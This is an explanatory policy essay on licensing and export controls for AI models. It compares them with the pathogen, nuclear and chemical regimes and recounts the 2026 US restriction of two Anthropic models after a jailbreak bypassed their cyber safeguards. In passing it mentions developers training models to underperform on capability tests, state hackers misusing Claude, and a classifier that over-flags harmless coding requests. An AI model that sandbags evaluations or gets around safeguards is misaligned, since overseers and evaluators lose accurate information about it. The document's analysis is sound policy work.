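The rules on holders and staff would carry over to AI fairly easily. A license could cover a particular model at particular sites, and only approved people could reach its weights. Cloud companies that store the weights would need licenses too. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations in 2024 and 8,902 people with active background assessments, and it denied access to 18 people. Far fewer than 230 companies develop frontier models.

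Thiergart's objection that government clearances take too long for the AI industry applies less to this kind of check, which is much lighter. The check excludes people in certain legal categories, such as felons, fugitives and citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, but not foreigners in general.

The duty to report a loss carries over to AI models too, and the EternalBlue case showed how much an early warning can help. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. They recovered the material in one case, and the other eight turned out to be record-keeping errors. This is reassuring but inconclusive, since someone who took a little material to grow elsewhere might leave no gap in the records.

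No agency could license a chatbot's customers this way, because the service in the earlier example had 100 million users, more than 11,000 times as many people as the program oversees. But a government could license the smaller number who get less restricted versions. The select-agent rules also give a refused person 180 days to file a formal written appeal, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs don't. The appeal isn't fully independent, because the Secretary of Health and Human Services decides it and the Secretary's department also makes the original decision.

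The comparison is weakest for the subscriber. The select-agent rules require approval to possess a germ, but not to read about how it grows. The chatbot gave him an explanation, which is more like a textbook or advice from a chemist than a vial. The comparison works better for hacking, because a model can carry out the attack itself, and for stolen weights, which give the thief all the model's capabilities.

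### A list that keeps up

Ebola virus will probably be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now, and an expert can identify it from a sample. A model's abilities become known only through testing, and people can disagree about the results. The government reviews the select-agent list every two years. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 34-fold between reviews.

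Even the list of pathogens has a key limitation, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The list covers only whole genomes, which leaves out shorter sequences of concern. The screening of DNA orders is a separate safeguard.

A regulator could list abilities instead of models, for example the ability to break into a well-protected network without human help. Every developer would then have to test its models for the listed abilities to find out whether it needed a license. Two provisions in the select-agent rules suggest how this might work.

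The first deals with weakened germs. A laboratory can ask the government to exempt a strain that has lost its virulence, but the exemption ends if anyone restores the virulence. A developer could likewise seek an exemption for a model that lacks weapons knowledge because the developer filtered its training data. A company that trained the model on that knowledge would need a license. The government could enforce this against a company but hardly against an anonymous person who had downloaded the weights.

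The second covers hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. They need no certificate, but they must secure the sample, report it, and generally destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days. A small developer that unexpectedly found a dangerous ability while testing its model would be in a similar position. It could transfer the weights to a licensed company or delete them, though either would be a heavy loss if it had spent most of its money on the model.

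### What the pathogen rules cost researchers

Some of the people who work with dangerous germs develop vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* describes a warning by Casadevall and Relman that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for such harm by analyzing publications on anthrax and Ebola. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterward. CMU Portugal, a program linked to the researchers' university, puts the overall increase in funding per paper at roughly two- to fivefold and adds that the laws restricted collaboration with other countries.

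The laws may not be the only cause. The letters also brought a lot of new money into the field, and some of it presumably went to buildings, equipment and newcomers who had not yet published. The numbers of papers and researchers grew after 2002, so the rules evidently didn't stop the research, but they probably made it more expensive.

The 2010 order acknowledged the concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate work. It told officials to consider shortening the list as well as creating Tier 1, so that the strictest rules would apply to only a few agents. Licensing for AI could follow the same pattern and exempt most models. A small biology laboratory that needed a licensed model would still have the same paperwork as a large drug company, with fewer people to do it.

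### Plutonium by the kilogram

Nuclear rules address two threats. *Physical protection* is each country's defense against thieves and saboteurs. Under *safeguards*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that the country isn't diverting its own material to weapons.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, grades protection by the type and amount of material.

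| Category | Unirradiated plutonium | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Minimum protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Everything in Category II, plus access only for people judged trustworthy, and guards in close contact with a response force |
| II | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | Constant surveillance and a barrier with few, controlled entrances |
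| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

RAND's five security levels for model weights resemble these categories for nuclear material, but a nuclear plant can find its category by weighing its material, while a developer has no comparable way to find its level. A plant can also reduce its obligations by keeping less material. A developer that deletes nine of its ten copies of a model's weights has fewer places to guard, but the remaining copy is as dangerous as all ten were.

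The IAEA's safeguards depend on *material accountancy*, which compares the amount of nuclear material a plant should have, according to its records, with the amount it actually has. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg. Its records should show 80 kg. If the plant measures only 79.5 kg, the 0.5 kg difference is *material unaccounted for*.

Some difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is normal, because no measurement is exact, and the uncertainty grows with the amount of material. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. Most of their inspections follow a set program, whether or not anything looks wrong.

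The IAEA (2022) judges how much missing material matters by the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 80 kg error in the example is therefore ten significant quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that these numbers date from 1977, when an advisory group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. The group also proposed goals for the speed and probability of detecting a diversion and for the rate of false alarms.

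For model weights, the significant quantity is one copy. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of unirradiated plutonium within about a month. Even with the cap on outgoing data in the earlier example, a thief could copy the weights in less than a month, so a monthly check would come too late.

### Counting chips

Because weights are so hard to count, several authors would count advanced chips instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals by Sastry and colleagues and others to treat these chips as the counterpart of plutonium and enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of them, and few companies can make them. The review also describes Baker's argument that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods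 in advance.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts the comparison between chips and nuclear material, but notes that chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with the instruments that find smuggled plutonium.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a deeper objection. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and look for traces of uranium without being able to build a bomb, but an inspector checking what a model can do needs abilities closer to those of the model or its developer. AISI has had trouble building tests that stay hard for the newest models, which gives this objection some support.

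Counting chips could help a government find out who is training the next frontier model, but it would reveal much less about who is using existing ones. Subscribers use the company's chips rather than their own, and matching an older frontier model takes less and less hardware.

Some authors want to copy the bargain behind nuclear safeguards. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology if they comply with safeguards, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study by Klein and Patrick of this arrangement as a model for AI. An AI version might offer powerful models to countries that accept inspections. That would at least give an honest security team in an excluded country a way to qualify for access, which it now lacks.

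The nuclear bargain has also caused lasting resentment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons while forbidding others to acquire them, which countries without them have consistently contested. An AI treaty led by the United States and China would probably face the same complaint.

### Chemicals judged by their purpose

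The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to the man with the toxic agent, because it has to deal with materials that are useful in ordinary industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 has chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold no more than one metric ton of them in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
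- Schedule 2 has chemicals with some commercial use that pose a significant risk. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 has chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, a weapon in the First World War and now a raw material for plastics.

Countries declare the plants that make or use these chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, visit the plants to check the declarations.

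The ban covers more than the scheduled chemicals. Under the *general purpose criterion*, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Chlorine is on no schedule, and the treaty lets a water company keep a tank of it, but Syrian forces were using a chemical weapon when they dropped cylinders of it on towns.

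The criterion also covers chemicals that the drafters had not anticipated. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which was not on any of the treaty's schedules at the time. The treaty already banned that use, although the change that added such agents to Schedule 1 did not take effect until June 2020. A list of dangerous models would go out of date much faster, so a rule based on purpose would be even more useful for AI.

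Developers already have a similar rule, since their terms of service forbid weapons work with any model. Countries in the Convention must also apply its prohibitions to everyone in their territory, so the subscriber is probably breaking the law even before he asks his question.

Purpose is hard to prove. The type and quantity of a chemical provide some evidence, since a few tons of thiodiglycol would be normal at an ink factory but hard to explain at a farmhouse. The length of a question to an AI model about a failed reaction doesn't indicate the sender's purpose, so a company has to judge it from other evidence, such as a verified occupation.

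### Treaties, licenses and regulators

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical regimes as the strongest precedents for an AI agreement because both combine legal obligations with inspections and international oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious, citing Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none of them fits AI perfectly and that the most useful precedent depends on which risks materialize. If biological misuse were the main danger, the pathogen rules would probably be a more useful precedent than arms control.

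*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows safeguards from dangerous industries. Some chemical plants automatically inject a neutralizer when they detect someone extracting a hazardous chemical without authorization, and Fable 5's classifiers do something similar when they pass a request to a weaker model. The strategy also calls for governments to help test safeguards, since much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. But it doubts that licensing would work, because the best practices for AI may change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones.

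The select-agent rules partly address the first objection. Each laboratory bases its security plan on an assessment of its own site, and it may replace many of the standard measures with others at least as strong. Every year it must also hold a drill and review the plan. A license for AI developers could be equally flexible about methods.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. CDC has long employed people who work with dangerous germs themselves, and few governments have comparable staff for frontier models. AISI shows that a government can hire some, but a licensing agency would need enough of them to judge every applicant, including companies that pay far better.

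## Can export controls be written for models?

Export controls are government rules on what may leave the country and who abroad may have it. They have covered software and technical information for decades, unlike the rules for pathogens and plutonium. Cremean (2026) describes US export controls as restrictions on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The United States and China have both tried to extend export controls to model weights.

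### How a control list works

*Dual-use* controls cover things with both civilian and military uses. Suppose an American firm wants to sell a foreign buyer a glass-lined chemical reactor, which can make medicines or nerve agents. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, the firm has to answer several questions:

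1. *Is the item on the control list?* The list describes items by technical features, such as a reactor's volume and lining, and gives each entry a number.
2. *Where is it going?* The entry determines which destinations require a license. The reactor could go to Germany without one but not to Egypt.
3. *Who will use it, and for what?* Even an unlisted item needs a license if the firm knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons.
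4. *Has BIS written to the firm?* BIS can tell a single company in confidence that it needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains these "is informed" letters.

Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. If the firm shows controlled reactor designs to an Egyptian engineer in its Ohio office, the law treats this as an export to Egypt, called a *deemed export*.

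The regulations do not apply to published information, so anyone can send a textbook on reactor design anywhere. This exclusion respects freedom of speech and spares officials from trying to control what anyone can already get.

One country's refusal to export an item achieves little if the buyer can get it from another. The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology among 42 countries, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India and Russia. Members agree on common lists and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but each writes its own law and grants its own licenses. Every member must consent to a change in the lists, so Russia could block an entry for AI models. China, where most of the leading open models come from, isn't a member.

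### Encryption and intrusion software

Until 1996 the United States regulated strong encryption software as a weapon. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991, prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The rules excluded published information, so in 1994 the State Department let anyone export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but it refused permission to export a disk containing the same code.

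Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he would have needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in May 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The restraint was unlawful because officials had unlimited discretion and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Three months later another appeals court held that the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee protects source code.

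US export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption but did not stop it. To comply, American companies sold foreign customers versions with deliberately short keys. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites of the time into using keys that short.

Wassenaar's members had a similar experience with hacking tools. In December 2013 they added an entry aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. It covered tools for creating, delivering or controlling *intrusion software*, roughly meaning software that evades a computer's defenses to take data or change how a program runs. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, use such tools too. When BIS proposed in May 2015 to write the entry into US law, security researchers objected that they might need a license to report a flaw to a foreign software maker,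 or to discuss one with a foreign colleague in the same office.

BIS dropped that version. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and the United States' own narrower rule took effect in March 2022. Settling one definition had taken more than eight years. Even two years, the interval between reviews of the select-agent list, would be a long time for AI models.

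### A threshold for weights

The United States first put model weights on its control list in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time.

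The entry excluded published weights, so a developer might have needed a license to send a model to a customer in India but not to publish its weights online. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, which put the marginal-risk argument into law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of such exemptions.

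The entry never had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS referred to a rescission in its press release, so many accounts say the rule ended then, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US control list no longer has an entry for model weights.

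### Rented chips

The new rule is about remote access to chips. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close that route. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide the computing power of more than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide such companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

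The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may revise it. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to expand its authority in this area.

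Chip controls affect models indirectly. They could slow a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model on rented hardware or run a stolen one for millions of customers. A small espionage unit running a stolen model for itself would probably need far fewer than 760 chips. The man with the toxic agent uses the chatbot company's own servers, so the rule doesn't affect him.

### China's draft

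On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require a license for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The entry for large models covers weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code and training methods. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

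- *Compute.* The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it. As of October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that figure, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
- *Size.* It has at least two trillion parameters, or weights. Four Chinese models do, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- *Rank.* It is in the world's top ten on a mainstream evaluation. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialized ability, safety, training efficiency or even how much people use it.

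Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what the state classifies as "core data". It would also ban exports of AI tools for writing and disguising malicious code if they could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes. AI tools that help find vulnerabilities would only need a license, because defenders use them too. Wassenaar's experience suggests that the final text should also state explicitly that researchers may report flaws to foreign companies.

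The draft doesn't cover hosted access, so foreign customers could keep using the strongest Chinese models that way. It also doesn't cover weights that are already public. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry has promised to clear new open releases immediately once the developer files an application. An analyst quoted there said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. If clearance is automatic, the license will mainly serve as a register of releases.

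Comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated December 1, says the final scope will be settled after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still describes a proposal. This is weak evidence, because both firms may have written their notes before the deadline.

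One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16. A Chinese company must now register before it sells any of the 40 technologies abroad, licenses them to foreign users or comes under foreign control. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. ChinaTalk suggests that the ministries are collecting data to help decide what to license.

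### Compute, size and rank

The three tests differ in how easily a developer can apply them and in how closely they follow danger.

| Test | When the developer knows the result | Dangerous models it can miss | Safer models it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Before training | Models trained more efficiently or by distillation | Large models with weapons knowledge filtered out |
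| Number of weights | Before training | Smaller models with strong hacking skills | The same |
| Top-ten rank | After release, and it can change weekly | Models that have slipped to eleventh place | Models that rank high for popularity or safety |

Training compute is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but the level of capability it indicates changes over time. If better algorithms have kept halving the compute needed about every eight months, a developer in November 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 using about a seventh as many. The largest Chinese models have used more than that but remain well below the 10²⁶ threshold.

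A single threshold also applies equally to models in every field. The 2023 US executive order that introduced the 10²⁶ figure set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, in an attempt to account for small, specialized models that might be dangerous in one field.

Developers choose a model's size, so they can keep it just under two trillion. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, is below that line, and so is every model from DeepSeek, whose models hackers favor. Only the rank test could catch models like these, and it wouldn't apply to the existing ones because their weights are already public. Rank does depend on what a model can do, but only relative to its competitors, so a model could fall outside the test after ten better ones appear and still be just as able to help the hospital's intruders.

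Export controls would fit the hazard best if they were based on tests for dangerous abilities. But publishing a test would help developers prepare for it, including any who wanted to train a model to do badly on it. If the test is secret, outsiders can't check which models it covers or why. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a White House executive order of June 2026 on voluntary government previews of new models has this problem because its threshold is classified. A sensible compromise would use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which models need a license.

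### Preventing harm or keeping a lead

Governments use export controls both to prevent harm and to keep an economic lead, and these purposes can require opposite decisions. Cremean lists both, noting that adversaries and competitors can use American AI to build up their armies and their economies. A government that wants to prevent harm should worry about a dangerous model in anyone's hands and has no reason to withhold a harmless one. If it wants to keep an economic lead, it may refuse to let a foreign hospital have software for reading X-rays, or it may want the whole world to use its models.

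In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued for that last course. He wrote in a social media post that America needed to offer the best open models for others to build on "and for America to export" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban OpenWeight AI Models*, 2025). He was concerned with market share and did not address whether such models could help someone make a weapon.

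China's draft mixes protecting property with preventing harm, and ChinaTalk notes that Xi Jinping treats the protection of intellectual property as part of national security. The three tests for large models look mostly like protection of property. Popularity or training efficiency makes a model valuable without making it dangerous, and a rule meant to prevent harm would be unlikely to single out models that rank high for safety. The draft also leaves hosted access alone, which makes sense for protecting property because a customer who only sees answers can't copy the weights directly. But this does little to prevent misuse, since the hospital's intruders could rent the same model. The ban on tools for writing malicious code is much closer to a rule for preventing harm.

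An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls can buy time and complicate a rival's progress but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers everywhere now release and adapt open models.

National borders are a poor basis for preventing harm, because no export takes place when a subscriber is a citizen and resident of the chatbot company's own country. Another Just Security article argues that governments should judge how risky each model is and choose a suitable form of release, instead of trying to keep public information from particular people. A third, on model outputs, points out that the regulations assume separate transfers between known parties, whereas a chatbot produces unlimited answers for users who may be anonymous (Just Security). Lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model is an export, a question the US government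 raised in June 2026 when it restricted two of Anthropic's models.

Controls can also get in the way of safety work. A developer may need a license before a foreign toxicologist on its staff can read a model's answers about nerve agents to check whether they are correct. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

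### Where a control could still work

Khawam argues that a developer loses control of an open model's weights once it publishes them, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints" (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). One obvious candidate is the moment before publication, when a single company still holds the file and a regulator knows which company to approach. Another is the hardware that the largest models need. The November rule uses the hardware chokepoint, but both governments have held back from controlling weights before publication. The United States excluded published weights from 4E091, and China promised immediate clearance.

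Refusing permission to publish would again raise the question from Bernstein's case. If weights are speech, an American licensing system for them is a prior restraint. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mostly aren't speech. People write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

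One Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to count as "pure speech", because developers build them out of human expression, and that courts should therefore apply their strictest standard to laws that restrict them. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is hard to call a message from any person, since it may be one that nobody at the company holds, but that this doesn't put weights and outputs entirely outside the First Amendment.

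Comparing model weights with source code supports Rozenshtein's position, because nobody can read a trillion numbers as an argument. His position is weaker for researchers, who exchange weights to show one another what they have found. Bernstein's judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive, so the ruling would not have settled the question for weights even if it had stood.

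Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. US courts have long required such protections where officials license speech. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, that a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor must prove its case there. A licensing agency could meet these requirements with little difficulty if it had good evidence that a model was dangerous. They would be harder to meet if the evidence was classified, and they would rule out leaving an application unanswered for months. By contrast, the restriction in an "is informed" letter applies as soon as the company receives it.

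## What happened when the United States put export controls on two models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that ran only on hosted servers. Officials were worried about what people with valid accounts might get the models to do. The dispute did not involve stolen weights or a break-in at the developer.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted security teams the same day. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 with Anthropic and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*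 (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the news to the administration.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. Harvard Law Review explains that the regulations count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States as a foreign national. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

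Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Sorting the users would have been hard even with more time. An internet connection gives some indication of a customer's location, but not of their citizenship. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that businesses might have to check which employees and contractors could reach a restricted model indirectly, for example through a sales platform or an automated agent.

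### The return of the models

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would have it. The approved organizations were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners four days later.

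Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

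Anthropic described its side of the agreement in more detail. It promised government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests. It had also trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the agreement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers.

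The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute, tested the safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong", but it gave no figures. If this account is accurate, Commerce's specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. The order could still have been justified, since a strong safeguard can have a serious hole, but their assessment suggests that this hole was small.

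### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a rule that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

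Commerce delivered the order as an "is informed" letter. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that those concerned particular buyers. This one covered nearly all of the world's population. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use a rule about specific countries' spies to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, but accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the fear of diversion some factual basis.

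Lawyers were more troubled by the idea that answering a prompt could be an export at all. BIS had considered similar questions three times:

- In January 2009 BIS gave its advice that renting out computing power was not an export. The opinion, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), added that the provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
- In 2011 the question was about foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers. BIS held that their work was not a deemed export of the customers' data, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Giving them other controlled software or technology still could be.
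- In 2014 BIS considered customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software", even if the customers were foreign governments using restricted encryption.

These opinions only partly help Anthropic. In all three cases, the computers stored or processed the customers' own data, whereas a chatbot can tell its customers things they didn't know. BIS also acknowledged in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" when someone uses software remotely. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government could argue this applies to AI models. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's answer might qualify if it helped a foreign customer build a controlled hacking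 tool.

That theory would cover particular answers, while Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model hasn't yet written give at most *potential* access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backward from it to the source code. Distillation looks like a similar case.

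The government's argument is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, which are the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that restricting them would also shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The exemption in the June 26 letter let them work with Mythos 5 again.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over remote access, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the bill has not become law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about an existing power. Senator Dave McCormick is one of the bill's sponsors in the Senate, and his office said only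 that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

No court has decided whether the 2018 act authorized the order. Legion, an American legal software company with some Canadian developers working in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond the act. The company dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government could therefore claim the same authority over another model.

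An older rule fits the man with the toxic agent better because it is about purpose rather than nationality. BIS pointed out in its 2009 opinion that an American company needs a license for any service that it knows will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, even if the service is not an export. Being aware of a high probability that it will counts as knowledge, but the company will rarely know enough for the rule to apply.

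### The case for the order

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that the order was a last resort.

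The order is easier to defend given what officials could have known that Friday. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress toward a universal jailbreak. Officials also had reason to fear diversion to a foreign government, because Anthropic had reported seven months earlier that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to break into several organizations. Unlike a successful attack on a hospital, a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, because the developer can switch a hosted model back on.

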